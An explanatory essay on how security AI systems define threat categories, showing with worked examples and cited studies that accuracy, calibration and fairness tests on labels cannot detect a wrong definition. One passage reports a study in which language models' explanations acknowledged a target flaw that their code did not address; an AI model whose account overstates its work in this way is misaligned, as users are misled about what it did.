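# How threat categories are defined in security AI, and why model tests miss errors in the definition

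## What a threat category is and three ways it can be wrong

A threat category is a class such as terrorist, combatant or fraudster. Security agencies, armed forces, banks and welfare offices use software to sort people, places and transactions into these categories. People usually define a category while drafting a statute, policy memo, form or instructions for clerks, often well before any engineer trains a model on the definition. A model that correctly applies a poor definition can still pick out the wrong people. Engineers normally test a model by comparing its answers with recorded answers, but this test misses errors in the definition when the recorded answers come from that same definition.

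### From a purpose to an action

Suppose an interior ministry wants software that finds people who are preparing an attack, so that police can stop them. The ministry and its numbers are fictional.

People prepare attacks mostly in private, so a ministry lawyer looks for something officials can observe. She writes a memo that defines a "subject of concern" as anyone with active links to a listed violent organisation. Clerks can't see links either, so she adds five signs: a trip to a certain border district, a phone call with a known member, money sent to certain accounts, a purchase of certain chemicals, and use of a prepaid phone. Anyone with two or more signs within a year counts as a subject of concern. Clerks then go through 20,000 old intelligence files and mark each person yes or no.

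Most travellers have no intelligence file, so engineers train a model on the clerks' answers. The model uses a traveller's bookings, phone records and bank transfers to estimate whether a clerk with a file on the traveller would answer yes. It gives every traveller a score from 0 to 100, and border officers stop and question anyone who scores above 80.

The people preparing an attack are the *intended class*, the class named in the system's stated purpose. The people who show two or more of the five signs are the *working category*, the class defined by the rules in use. Each sign is an *indicator*, each recorded "yes" or "no" is a *label*, and 80 is the *threshold*, the score above which officers act.

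Real systems have the same structure. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists, for eight of them, what the developer wanted to predict and what the model actually predicts. A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to predict maltreatment, but its model predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years. A health-care tool from Optum is meant to predict medical risk, but its model predicts costs. Even a category that looks like plain fact requires a similar decision. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that lenders have to choose how many months of missed payments count as "default".

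### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose the ministry screens a million travellers in a year, and 1,000 of them meet the two-indicator rule. The *base rate*, the share of the screened population that belongs to the category, is 0.1%. With the threshold at 80, the model flags 1,500 people, of whom 600 meet the rule. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, which is 600 out of 1,500, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of the category that the model flags, which is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. If the ministry moves the threshold to 90, the model might flag 500 people, 350 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 70% and a recall of 35%.

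Where to put the threshold depends on how bad it is to question a harmless traveller and how bad it is to miss a dangerous one, and people disagree about that. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a public dispute over one such threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, used Amazon's face-recognition service to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a risky task. Dobbe and colleagues interpret the dispute as a disagreement about whom to protect, with Amazon concerned about its contracts with customers and the ACLU about the communities exposed to the system.

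Base rates also differ from place to place. If the ministry takes its model to a region where only 100 travellers in a million meet the rule, and the model performs as before on both members and non-members, it will flag about 60 of the 100 and about 900 other people. Precision drops from 40% to 6%. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use before trial, had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending in some jurisdictions was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, and that its thresholds therefore led to too many detentions.

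Engineers usually compute precision and recall on labelled cases that they kept out of training, which is called *model-level evaluation*. In the ministry's case, "belongs to the category" means "meets the two-indicator rule, according to the file". The calculation does not include how many of the 600 were preparing an attack.

### Three places where the system can go wrong

A *definition error* is a mismatch between whether a traveller is preparing an attack and whether they meet the rule. A *record error* is a mismatch between whether they meet the rule and how they are labelled. A *model error* is a mismatch between their label and whether the model flags them.

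| Traveller | Preparing an attack | Meets the rule | Label | Flagged | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | no | yes | yes | yes | definition |
| Bomb-maker working alone | yes | no | no | no | definition |
| Teacher with a namesake | no | no | yes | yes | record |
| Lorry driver | no | no | no | yes | model |
| Second lone bomb-maker | yes | no | no | yes | definition and model |

The reporter travels to the border district and phones a member of the organisation for an interview. Those are two indicators, so the clerk correctly enters a yes and the model's output matches, but she is not preparing an attack. The bomb-maker is preparing one, but he buys the chemicals and does nothing else on the list, so he correctly gets a no. The teacher shares a name and a birth year with a man who sent money to a listed account, and a clerk has merged their files. The lorry driver has a correct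 no in his file, but the model gives him a score of 86 because his bookings resemble those of the organisation's couriers.

Each fault needs a different repair. Engineers can often reduce errors like the lorry driver's with more data or a better model. Somebody has to correct the teacher's file. The reporter's case requires rewriting the memo, and improving the model won't help her. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that when the target is poor, more data only makes the model better at capturing the flaw.

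In the last row, the model flags the second bomb-maker only because his bookings happen to look like a courier's. An evaluator who goes by the labels will count this as a false alarm, and an engineer who then trains the model to avoid it will teach it to let the bomb-maker through.

A team at the AI company DeepMind drew a related distinction in 2018. As Analytics India Magazine summarised it, the team separated the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A definition error is a mismatch between the first two. The scheme has no separate category for the problem with the teacher's merged file, which is too common in security work to leave out.

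### Why choosing the category is part of alignment

Alignment, in its plainest sense, means making an AI system pursue what it is meant to pursue. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the word: getting a system to do reliably what people want from it, keeping deployed systems from creating or worsening harmful social trends, and preventing future systems from taking control. Threat categories mainly concern the first, though the second also matters when the intended class is itself unjust. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives a military version of the first, defining alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set.

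Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the alignment problem as the gap between what people want from a system and the stand-in, or proxy, that it learns from. For a classifier like the ministry's, the proxy is agreement with the labels, and training adjusts the model to match them as closely as possible. The labels follow the two-indicator rule, so the lawyer who wrote the rule set the model's objective, even if she didn't know about the model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that the resulting failure can persist even when learning goes perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the usual term, outer misalignment, for an objective that departs from the developer's intended goal.

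The ministry's rule counts trips and phone calls partly because the ministry has records of them. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), designers choose many objectives this way, favouring what is easy to measure over what captures the goal.

Any of this counts as an error only if the ministry fixed the intended class in advance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if nobody fixes the intention independently of the outcome, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. The minister could then insist after a bombing by a loner that the system was always supposed to catch loners, or after a scandal over the reporter that it was never supposed to touch the press.

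### Why nobody files it as a design decision

In the ministry's case, parliament approved the list of organisations, so that part counts as law. The memo counts as policy, and the clerks' work as data preparation. When the engineers open the table, they see a column headed "subject of concern" with a yes or no in every row, and the entries look like facts about the world.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, spent six months with a corporate data science team, watching how it turned a business goal into a variable to predict. In their hiring example, an employer who wants "good" staff may settle for staff with high predicted sales because sales are easier to monitor. They found that most ethical assessments leave out this translation and examine only the finished model.

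Programmers also make some of the choices that define a category. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that programmers who have to turn an imprecise policy into code may fill the gaps with their own judgements. A programmer who decides whether a missed call counts as phone contact, or whether a year runs from the trip or from the date of the search, slightly changes the category.

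A language model may now make that choice. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the experimenters had randomly instructed their AI agent to favour. Zhang and Coston themselves asked 11 models to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment, using data that could mislead them. In the child-welfare data, the task was to predict how children would fare without help, but those whom caseworkers had helped tended to do better afterwards, so their records made them look low-risk. With no hint in the prompt, the five newest models wrote code that handled the problem in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care ones. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not adequately address it. When the prompt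 spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate across the study reached 99 to 100%. None of these tasks came from security, but an analyst who gives a model the ministry's table and asks for a risk score leaves it much the same choice.

### Is this just policy-making under a new name?

A sceptic can reply that legislatures defined terrorists and smugglers, often badly, long before anyone trained a classifier, and that officials with paper forms have stopped many reporters. On this view, the term "alignment" adds only the suggestion that engineers should settle a political question. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give this view some support, saying that many of the dangers of automating existing rules are not specific to machine learning.

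A model leaves less room for second thoughts. An officer with a form can look at the reporter's press card and let the matter drop, but software has only the fields that somebody put into it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for a state-provided caregiver that included a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The ministry's model also applies the memo to a million travellers, most of whom no clerk would have looked at. It does so consistently, which is easy to mistake for doing it well. A consistent rule can still be a bad one, as in the chapter's example of a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes.

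Unlike a paper form, the system also comes with test scores. The ministry can tell parliament that, with the threshold at 90, the system has a precision of 70%. This means that seven in ten of the people stopped met the two-indicator rule, but many members will take it to mean that seven in ten were preparing attacks. Wang and colleagues found that developers of predictive systems commonly advertise accuracy, and that such claims help to justify and legitimise deployment. Passi and Barocas argue that when the same faulty process labelled both the training and the test data, no one can tell from the scores when the model is wrong.

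Deciding who counts as an attacker is a political decision, and calling their work "alignment" gives engineers no special right to make it. Once engineers train a model on the category, that decision also sets the model's objective, so a safety review that starts with the model starts too late to examine the decision.

### When people disagree about whom the system is for

"Preparing an attack" is a vague category, although we have so far assumed that the ministry knows whom it covers. If a man watches a bomb-making video, then buys fertiliser, then tells a friend that he is angry enough to do something, it is unclear at which point he entered the category.

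Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in a longer paper also titled *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle questions of this kind. They match three philosophical accounts of vagueness to habits in AI research. Epistemicists hold that a sharp line exists and that more information could reveal it. Engineers who take this view try to learn what people value from their behaviour, which works poorly when the behaviour is rare or when observing it would itself be wrong. Both problems arise with attack preparation. Ontic incomparabilists hold that there is no objective basis for preferring one definition to another. They typically respond by rejecting the system altogether, and Dobbe and colleagues leave open whether refusal alone can lead to anything better. Semantic indeterminists hold that a definition is as firm as a community's agreement on it, so two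 communities can confidently draw the line in different places. This account describes the dispute well enough, but it leaves designers or the people affected to deal with it.

They propose that developers work out with the people affected whom the system should serve, what it is for, and how others will evaluate it and hold it to account. They call this a sociotechnical specification. They also want channels for dissent and the option of not building the system. This remedy is less persuasive than their diagnosis. The argument is conceptual, with no trial showing that channels for dissent produce better categories, and it is hard to apply to security work, because people can hardly object to a category when they don't know they are in it.

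In the ministry, a prosecutor may mean people who have already committed a preparatory offence. An intelligence officer may mean people who could attack within a few years, and the border police may mean anyone worth questioning for ten minutes. Any of these could be the intended class, and collecting more data won't settle which one is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend debating separately whether a definition reflects what people want it to reflect and whether the instruments measure what the definition describes. People with no technical training can join the first debate, as long as someone has written the definition down where they can read it.

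Whether a case is a definition error can then depend on which reading of the intended class is used. The reporter is a definition error on the prosecutor's reading, but perhaps not on that of the border police, who might want to question her. The lone bomb-maker belongs to the intended class on all three readings, but the two-indicator rule leaves him out, so the ministry could correct that error without first deciding which reading it intends.

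## How a policy aim becomes a training label

Even when officials agree on whom they want to find, someone has to turn that aim into labels. This usually takes five steps, and different people tend to be in charge of each. Suppose a benefits office wants to stop fraud.

| Step | In the benefits office | Who usually decides | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop fraud | A minister or senior manager | A speech or strategy paper |
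| Definition | Knowingly giving false information to get a payment | Lawyers and policy staff | A statute or memo |
| Data field | The code that caseworkers enter when they close a case | An analyst, from what the database holds | An email, if anything |
| Yes-or-no rule | Yes if the code is "claimant at fault" and the overpayment is above €200 | An analyst or programmer | A line of code |
| Threshold | Visit the 100 people with the highest scores | The manager of the inspectors | A setting in the software |

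Each step can change who belongs to the category. The legal definition depends on what claimants knew when they filled in the form. The database has no field for that, so the analyst uses the closing code instead. Caseworkers enter "claimant at fault" both for people who lied and for people who misread a question. The €200 minimum then leaves out people who lied about small sums. The threshold depends on staffing, because the office has only enough inspectors for 100 visits.

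Each step also leaves less of a written record than the one before. Parliament may have debated the legal definition in public for months, but few people outside the data team will see the line of code that sets the €200 minimum. If a claimant asks a few years later why the minimum isn't €500, there may be nobody left who knows.

### How a car-loan company defined a good customer

Teams often go back and forth between these steps. Passi and Barocas describe one project at the company where they did fieldwork. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or short credit histories, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues judged quality by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually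 agreed that a good lead was someone who could get a loan from that particular dealer.

Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists said they could not predict approvals. The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. Using a single cutoff also saved the data scientist much of the work of reconciling the ranges. The goal "improve the quality of our leads" had become "predict whether this person's credit score is above 500". The models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

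An analyst later explained the failure by pointing out that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, most of which the company could not record. That explains why credit scores were hard to predict, but he did not return to the question of what makes a lead good.

The choice of target affected borrowers' chances of reaching a dealer. A model of dealers' decisions would have given most people some chance, but under the 500 rule, people below the cutoff might never have reached one, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the first version was fairer, because a model that copies dealers' past decisions also copies their biases.

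Data-mining researchers had noted since the 1990s that formulating the problem could take much of a project's effort. Passi and Barocas added that people also settle many of the ethical questions at this stage, and later studies of how teams choose targets build on their work. A target can be unfair because it is unevenly spread across groups, because the available data predict it less well for some groups, or because officials record it less accurately for some groups, as when developers use arrests as a stand-in for crime. At CarCorp, nobody explicitly debated these issues, and cost and available data had far more influence on the target. These findings come from one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in the company's other projects.

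### Making do with the data at hand

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care. Each described how, in a past project, they had chosen a target variable, the outcome that a model learns to predict. They then worked through an invented case, such as choosing a target for students who are "academically at-risk". "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is available. The interviewees worked in much this way, trying a target, looking at the results and adjusting it.

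They balanced five criteria:

- **Validity** is how well the target captures what the team wants to measure.
- **Predictability** is how accurately a model can predict the target.
- **Simplicity** is how easy the target is to explain and maintain. One analyst gave up a measure of student "engagement" that combined several outcomes, because colleagues distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new product features.
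- **Portability** is how easily the definition transfers to other places, such as clinics that keep different records.
- **Resource requirements** are what the target costs to build and keep up. A developer of a maths tutoring platform had few test scores to work with, but didn't want to take up more of pupils' school time with tests.

Several interviewees had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One continued with a project only if its AUC reached 0.7. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen yes a higher score than a randomly chosen no, so guessing gets 0.5.) The interviewees were more flexible about validity, especially when the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance comes as a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. They found that people in several projects had lowered their standards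 of validity to get better performance or a simpler target, which they call "standard erosion".

One interviewee wanted to predict complications from diabetes and began with a heart condition. That was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to biomarkers already among the model's inputs. This made it unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal. The interviewee accepted the weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but said it would matter more in a clinic.

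Good scores were not always decisive. Another interviewee had a model that accurately predicted coeliac test results, but then realised that the tested patients had already looked ill to their doctors, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone, including people who looked well. The team could find no way round this and dropped the project. Guerdan and colleagues recruited from their professional networks and interviewed only data scientists, so the interviews can't show how common either outcome is.

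### Why a swap can raise the score and miss the purpose

Suppose the benefits office pays 10,000 people, 100 of whom are committing fraud. The analyst's rule labels 150 people "yes", and 75 of those are committing fraud. Of the 100 people whom a mediocre model scores highest, 40 are labeled "yes" and 25 are committing fraud.

The analyst then tries a different target, "reported a change of address late". This also applies to 150 people, but only 6 of them are committing fraud. People who have been late before tend to be late again, and the model has everyone's past reporting dates, so 90 of its top 100 are now labelled yes.

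| Target | Precision | Recall | People committing fraud among the 100 visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant at fault, above €200 | 40% | 27% | 25 |
| Reported a change of address late | 90% | 60% | 4 |

The second model is much better at its task, but that task has little to do with fraud. The two precision figures measure performance on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better at finding fraud. The office also doesn't have the figures in the last column of the table, because its database doesn't record who is really committing fraud.

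Swapping targets can still be sensible. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning twelve hours ahead, but the signs may be too faint then for a model to detect. A model that predicts sepsis three or six hours ahead may be more useful because it is more reliable. Both targets concern the same illness, so a doctor can judge how much the shorter warning matters. The benefits office has no comparable way to judge how much it loses by predicting late paperwork.

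### Choosing a target with a machine's help

Software can now train and test a model for each possible target within seconds, so people can compare many more targets. Guo and colleagues tested how this affects which target people choose. They recruited 48 science and technology students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The students worked with survey data about university life during COVID-19. In one task, they chose a target for "academic performance suffered because of COVID-19", and in the other, a target for harm to mental health. They could use any one of ten yes-or-no survey answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and reported its recall.

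Each student did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each. One version gave no recommendations. The others ranked the targets by recall, by relevance to the goal, or by both. The version that used both put a target at the top if no other target beat it on both measures. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the target's wording with the goal's. Its estimates agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with each other.

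Students who saw the ranking by recall, or no ranking, chose targets with higher recall but lower relevance than students who saw relevance scores. The gap in relevance was more than one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Without recommendations, students typically began with relevant targets and drifted towards ones that scored better. They didn't seem to notice the loss of relevance. With every version of the software, students rated their final choice as "moderately relevant" on average, and their confidence did not differ significantly either.

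Guo and colleagues call this tendency "performance bias". They suggest that people pursue recall because it is an easy number to compare, while relevance takes judgement. Students were more reluctant to give up relevance when they saw a score for it, even a rough one. The researchers found this pattern both when they measured relevance with that same score, which could favour the students who had seen it, and when they used the participants' own judgements of which targets fitted the goal better.

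The experiment can't show how often teams face this choice, because Guo and colleagues picked the survey answers so that relevance and recall would conflict. They also acknowledge that domain experts may be less swayed by a high score than students are. The US Department of Defense paid for at least part of the work, although neither task concerned security.

### How the gap disappears from the summary

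A team may know that its target doesn't match its goal and say so, and readers can still miss it. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten papers, published between January 2023 and June 2024, that presented tools to help clinicians make decisions using the text in patient records. In three of them, the target did not match the clinical goal:

- **Back pain.** The goal was to find the best treatment for each patient. The model predicted which treatment patients had been referred to, and the developers had no data on whether it had worked.
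- **Depression in cancer patients.** The goal was to catch cases that doctors were missing. The patients whom doctors had missed were in the training data as "no depression".
- **Ear, nose and throat referrals.** The goal was to sort patients by the hospital's official criteria for urgency. The labels came from past decisions that did not always follow those criteria, and relabelling the records would have taken too long.

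All three teams discussed the problem in their papers. They carried on because the data could still serve other goals, such as saving clinicians' time, testing whether an extra source of data improved accuracy, or publishing something new. Their short summaries of the tools were less clear. The back-pain paper's abstract referred to "suggesting optimal treatments", which the model could not do. Kernahan and colleagues judged the other two summaries accurate, but both left out the limitation. A hospital manager who read that a model "identifies patients at risk for depression" would have no reason to suspect that it had learned to find the patients doctors were already finding. Kernahan and colleagues say they can't estimate how common the problem is from only ten papers.

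### What a vendor and the European Union have put in writing

These studies cover car loans, education, health care and a student survey. None covers a security agency, so applying them to threat categories involves some guesswork. The pressures they describe, such as missing data and the appeal of a single score, could easily arise in security work too. Some official documents from security and financial-crime work set out who makes each decision, but they don't record whether anyone changed a definition because the first one was hard to predict.

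Google Cloud sells banks software that scores their customers for money-laundering risk. The aim, according to its *AML AI overview*, is to identify more risk with fewer false positives. The training labels come from each bank's past investigations. Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case* defines a case as positive if the investigation led the bank to drop the customer, and negative if it ended with the bank keeping the customer. By this rule, a customer whom the bank reported to the authorities but kept would count as negative, although the overview also mentions such reports as training data. Each bank's investigators decide which customers are labeled positive or negative under Google's rule.

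The bank also enters how many customers it will investigate each month, which affects how the software evaluates the model. Google Cloud's *Class PerformanceTarget (0.1.3)* advises new users to enter their current monthly average, so the bank's existing workload helps determine the test. The main performance measure is "observed recall", which Google Cloud's *AML AI glossary* defines as the share of positive customers that the model would have flagged as high-risk. If most of the customers a bank has dropped are of one type, a model can get a high observed recall by finding more customers of that type. The glossary warns users not to read a risk score as the probability that someone is laundering money.

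The European Union's travel authorisation scheme, ETIAS, screens visitors who don't need a visa. It uses rules that officials set, with no trained model, and the law assigns the main decisions to named bodies. Under *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the EU regulation, the European Commission defines the security, immigration and epidemic risks in one legal act, then specifies them further in another. It must review the specific risks at least every six months. The scheme's central unit must consult a screening board before it turns these risks into indicators, which combine details such as age range, nationality, city of residence, education and occupation. The unit can't base an indicator on sex or age alone, or on information that reveals someone's race, religion or political opinions.

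This leaves a much better record than an analyst's line of code, but the definition still depends heavily on the available data. The law lists the evidence the Commission should use to define the risks, and most of the statistics on that list count overstays and refusals. Those figures include a visitor who overstays to work in a restaurant, but not one who plans an attack and leaves on time. For specific security threats, the Commission has to rely largely on what member states tell it.

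## Why accuracy tests cannot detect a wrong category

No matter how officials and analysts define a threat, a model trained on their definition can score well in tests even if it mostly flags the wrong people.

### A model with 90% precision

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group that also governs a region of a million people. The army wants software that finds the group's 1,000 fighters. Its analysts can't observe who fights, but they have the group's payroll for a few districts. They label everyone on it "yes", and engineers train a model to find similar people across the region.

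The group also pays 3,000 civil servants, such as teachers and water engineers. The intended class is fighters, but the working category is all 4,000 people the group pays. For simplicity, assume that the analysts never misfile anyone.

The model flags 4,000 people: 900 fighters, 2,700 civil servants and 400 others. The group pays the fighters and civil servants, 3,600 people in all, so the test gives a precision of 90%. The precision for fighters is 900 out of 4,000, or 22.5%. Better engineering would barely raise this figure, because a model that matched the label perfectly would flag all 4,000 people on the payroll, and only 25% of them are fighters.

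Suppose the engineers also try a second model, which happens to pick up signs of fighting. Of the 1,000 people it flags, 900 are fighters and the other 100 are not paid by the group.

| Model | People flagged | Precision by label | Recall by label | Precision for fighters | Recall for fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4,000 | 90% | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Perfect match with the label | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
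| Second model | 1,000 | 90% | 22.5% | 90% | 90% |

The second model finds as many fighters as the first and wrongly flags 100 people, compared with the first model's 3,100. But its measured precision is the same as the first model's and its measured recall is a quarter as high, so the engineers would discard it.

The army can see only the two columns headed "by label". Journalists reported 90% accuracy for Lavender, an Israeli target-scoring system covered in a later section, but that figure also means little unless we know which category it refers to.

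### How far apart the two errors can be

Write T for the truth about whether someone is a fighter, L for the label and f for the model's output, each of them a yes or a no. Engineers measure P(f≠L), the share of people for whom the model and the label disagree. The army needs P(f≠T), the share for whom the model is wrong about fighting. These two errors differ by at most the share of people whose label is wrong about fighting:

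|P(f≠T) − P(f≠L)| ≤ P(L≠T)

If the model is wrong about a person (f≠T), either the label is wrong too (L≠T), or the label is right and the model disagrees with it (f≠L). So P(f≠T) ≤ P(f≠L) + P(L≠T). The same argument with T and L swapped gives P(f≠L) ≤ P(f≠T) + P(L≠T). Together, the two inequalities prove the bound.

In the example, the first model disagrees with the label about 800 people, or 0.08% of the population, because it flagged 400 people who are not on the payroll and missed 400 who are. It is wrong about whether a person is fighting in 3,200 cases, or 0.32%. The gap between these two error rates is 0.24 percentage points, which is within the bound of 0.3 points set by the 3,000 people in a million who have the wrong label.

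These figures are tiny because almost everyone in the region is neither a fighter nor on the payroll. The army could truthfully announce that its model classifies 99.68% of the population correctly. Precision is measured only among flagged people, so the gap in precision can be much larger. Repeating the proof within the flagged group shows that the two precision figures differ by at most the share of flagged people with a wrong label, which is itself at most P(L≠T) divided by the share of the population that the model flags. Here that limit is 0.3% divided by 0.4%, or 75 percentage points, and the actual gap is 67.5 points. Threat categories are usually rare, so a mismatch that looks negligible across a whole population can account for most of the people whom officers stop or soldiers shoot at.

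### Why more test data doesn't help

If anyone knew P(L≠T), the army could use the bound to judge how far to trust its test. But P(L≠T) can't be calculated from the test set, because each row contains only a person's features and a label, not T.

Suppose two regions produce the same table. In one, everyone on the payroll fights, including the people who also teach or mend water pipes, so P(L≠T) is zero. In the other, only 1,000 of the 4,000 fight. An engineer who computes precision, recall or any other score from the table will get the same result for both regions. For any number q between 0 and 1, a region could produce this table while the label is wrong for a share q of the people. The table therefore contains no information about P(L≠T), however many rows it has.

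*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that the rates at which true classes turn into wrong labels are generally non-identifiable without added assumptions, meaning that the observed data alone cannot determine them.

An engineer could look at the flagged people and notice that most of them have office jobs. This would be a good idea, but her belief that people with office jobs rarely fight comes from what she knows about the region, and nothing in the table supports it. Someone who believed that the teachers were fighters in disguise could be reassured by the same rows.

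Several labels for each person can help if their errors are independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to recover error rates from multiple imperfect labels, provided that, among people who share the same true status and certain recorded details, a mistake in one label doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Without independence, according to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), researchers can generally only put limits on the error rates, and useful limits require evidence from outside the labels. Hiring three analysts to apply the payroll rule wouldn't meet the condition, because all three would say yes to every civil servant and the method would count their agreement as evidence that they were right.

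### Calibration and fairness scores

Besides precision and recall, engineers often report calibration, which measures, for example, whether 90% of the people who get a score of 90% have the label "yes". If the army's model gave each of its 4,000 flagged people a score of 90%, it would pass this check exactly. An officer who read the score as a 90% chance that the person fights would overstate the chance fourfold.

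Fairness tests have the same weakness. One of them, predictive parity, requires equal precision across populations. Suppose a model flags 2,000 people in the north and 2,000 in the south, and the group pays 1,800 of them in each region. Measured against the label, precision is 90% in both regions, so the model passes. But if 100 of those flagged in the north and 800 of those flagged in the south are fighters, the precision for fighters is 5% in the north and 40% in the south.

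*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this problem in COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Critics of that report replied that the tool was calibrated and satisfied predictive parity. Both sides measured reoffending by rearrest, which also depends on whom the police catch.

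Fogliato and colleagues asked how the results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. If 12% of white defendants had done so, white and Black defendants would have reoffended at the same rate. The gaps in the tool's error rates would still be larger than the measured ones for most ways of dividing the uncaught offenders between high and low scores. The 12% is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes for simplicity that there were no false arrests and that the police caught every Black reoffender. More broadly, the researchers argue that the recorded data generally can't rule out even the extreme cases, such as all the uncaught offenders having low scores. A related problem, selective labels, arises when officials learn outcomes only for the cases they investigate. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with first raising it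 in research on fairness, and a later section discusses it.

### Accuracy as matching labels

Many machine-learning researchers judge a model's accuracy by how well it reproduces reliable, representative labels. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2023) calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy and argues that it makes models look better than they are. He calls the underlying fault target specification bias, which is much the same as a definition error, and he too distinguishes it from mistakes in recording cases.

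In 1995, the computer scientist Rich Caruana was working on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. He trained a neural network on records of which patients had died, and it predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

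There was no sign that the deaths had been miscounted. Asthmatics did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively and often sent them straight to intensive care. The doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if everyone got the same care, and no hospital has records of that. If they had relied on the network, they might have sent asthmatics home. More accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The doctors recognised it because they could read the second program's rules and knew how their hospitals treated asthma.

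In a plain-language summary of the paper, Tal adds that this kind of bias tends to get worse as the data get better, because the misleading pattern is real. A complete copy of the payroll would likewise make the army's model better at finding civil servants.

Tal recommends borrowing from metrology, the science of measurement. When a laboratory checks a clock against one of the atomic clocks that serve as standards, it allows for the standard's own estimated bias, so that it judges the new clock by the definition of the second. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, relative to what decision-makers mean by the category. The aim is sensible, but metrologists can estimate a clock's bias because they have a detailed physical theory of how it works, and no army has a comparable theory of who becomes a fighter.

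The analogy also makes some security problems look harder than they are. Tal focuses on targets such as "deaths if everyone had the same care", which nobody can observe even in principle. But someone could find out whether a man fights for an armed group, at least for a sample of the people on the payroll.

### When wrong labels do little harm

Wrong labels don't always ruin a model. Suppose the army defines "fighter" correctly, but its clerks label people carelessly. They label a fighter "no" with probability a, the miss rate, and a non-fighter "yes" with probability b, the false-label rate. Within each class, the error rate doesn't depend on a person's features.

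Take people with features x, and let P(T=1|x) be the chance that such a person is a fighter. A "yes" can arise in two ways. The person is a fighter and the clerk gets it right, which has probability (1−a)P(T=1|x), or the person isn't a fighter and the clerk gets it wrong, which has probability b(1−P(T=1|x)). Adding these gives:

P(L=1|x) = (1−a−b)P(T=1|x) + b

This is a straight line, and it slopes upwards as long as a+b is below 1. People who are more likely to be fighters are then more likely to have the label "yes", so a model that correctly ranks people by how likely they are to have the label also correctly ranks them by how likely they are to be fighters. If a+b equals 1, the line is flat and the labels contain no information about who fights. If a+b is above 1, the line slopes downwards and the ranking is reversed.

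The threshold may still need to change. If the labels miss 20% of fighters and wrongly mark 1% of other people as fighters, a person with a 60% chance of being a fighter has a 48.4% chance of a "yes" label, and a person with a 10% chance has an 8.9% chance. The two people are still ranked correctly, but an officer who acts on scores above 50% will now pass over the first. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes it as well known that errors of this kind change only the best classifier's threshold.

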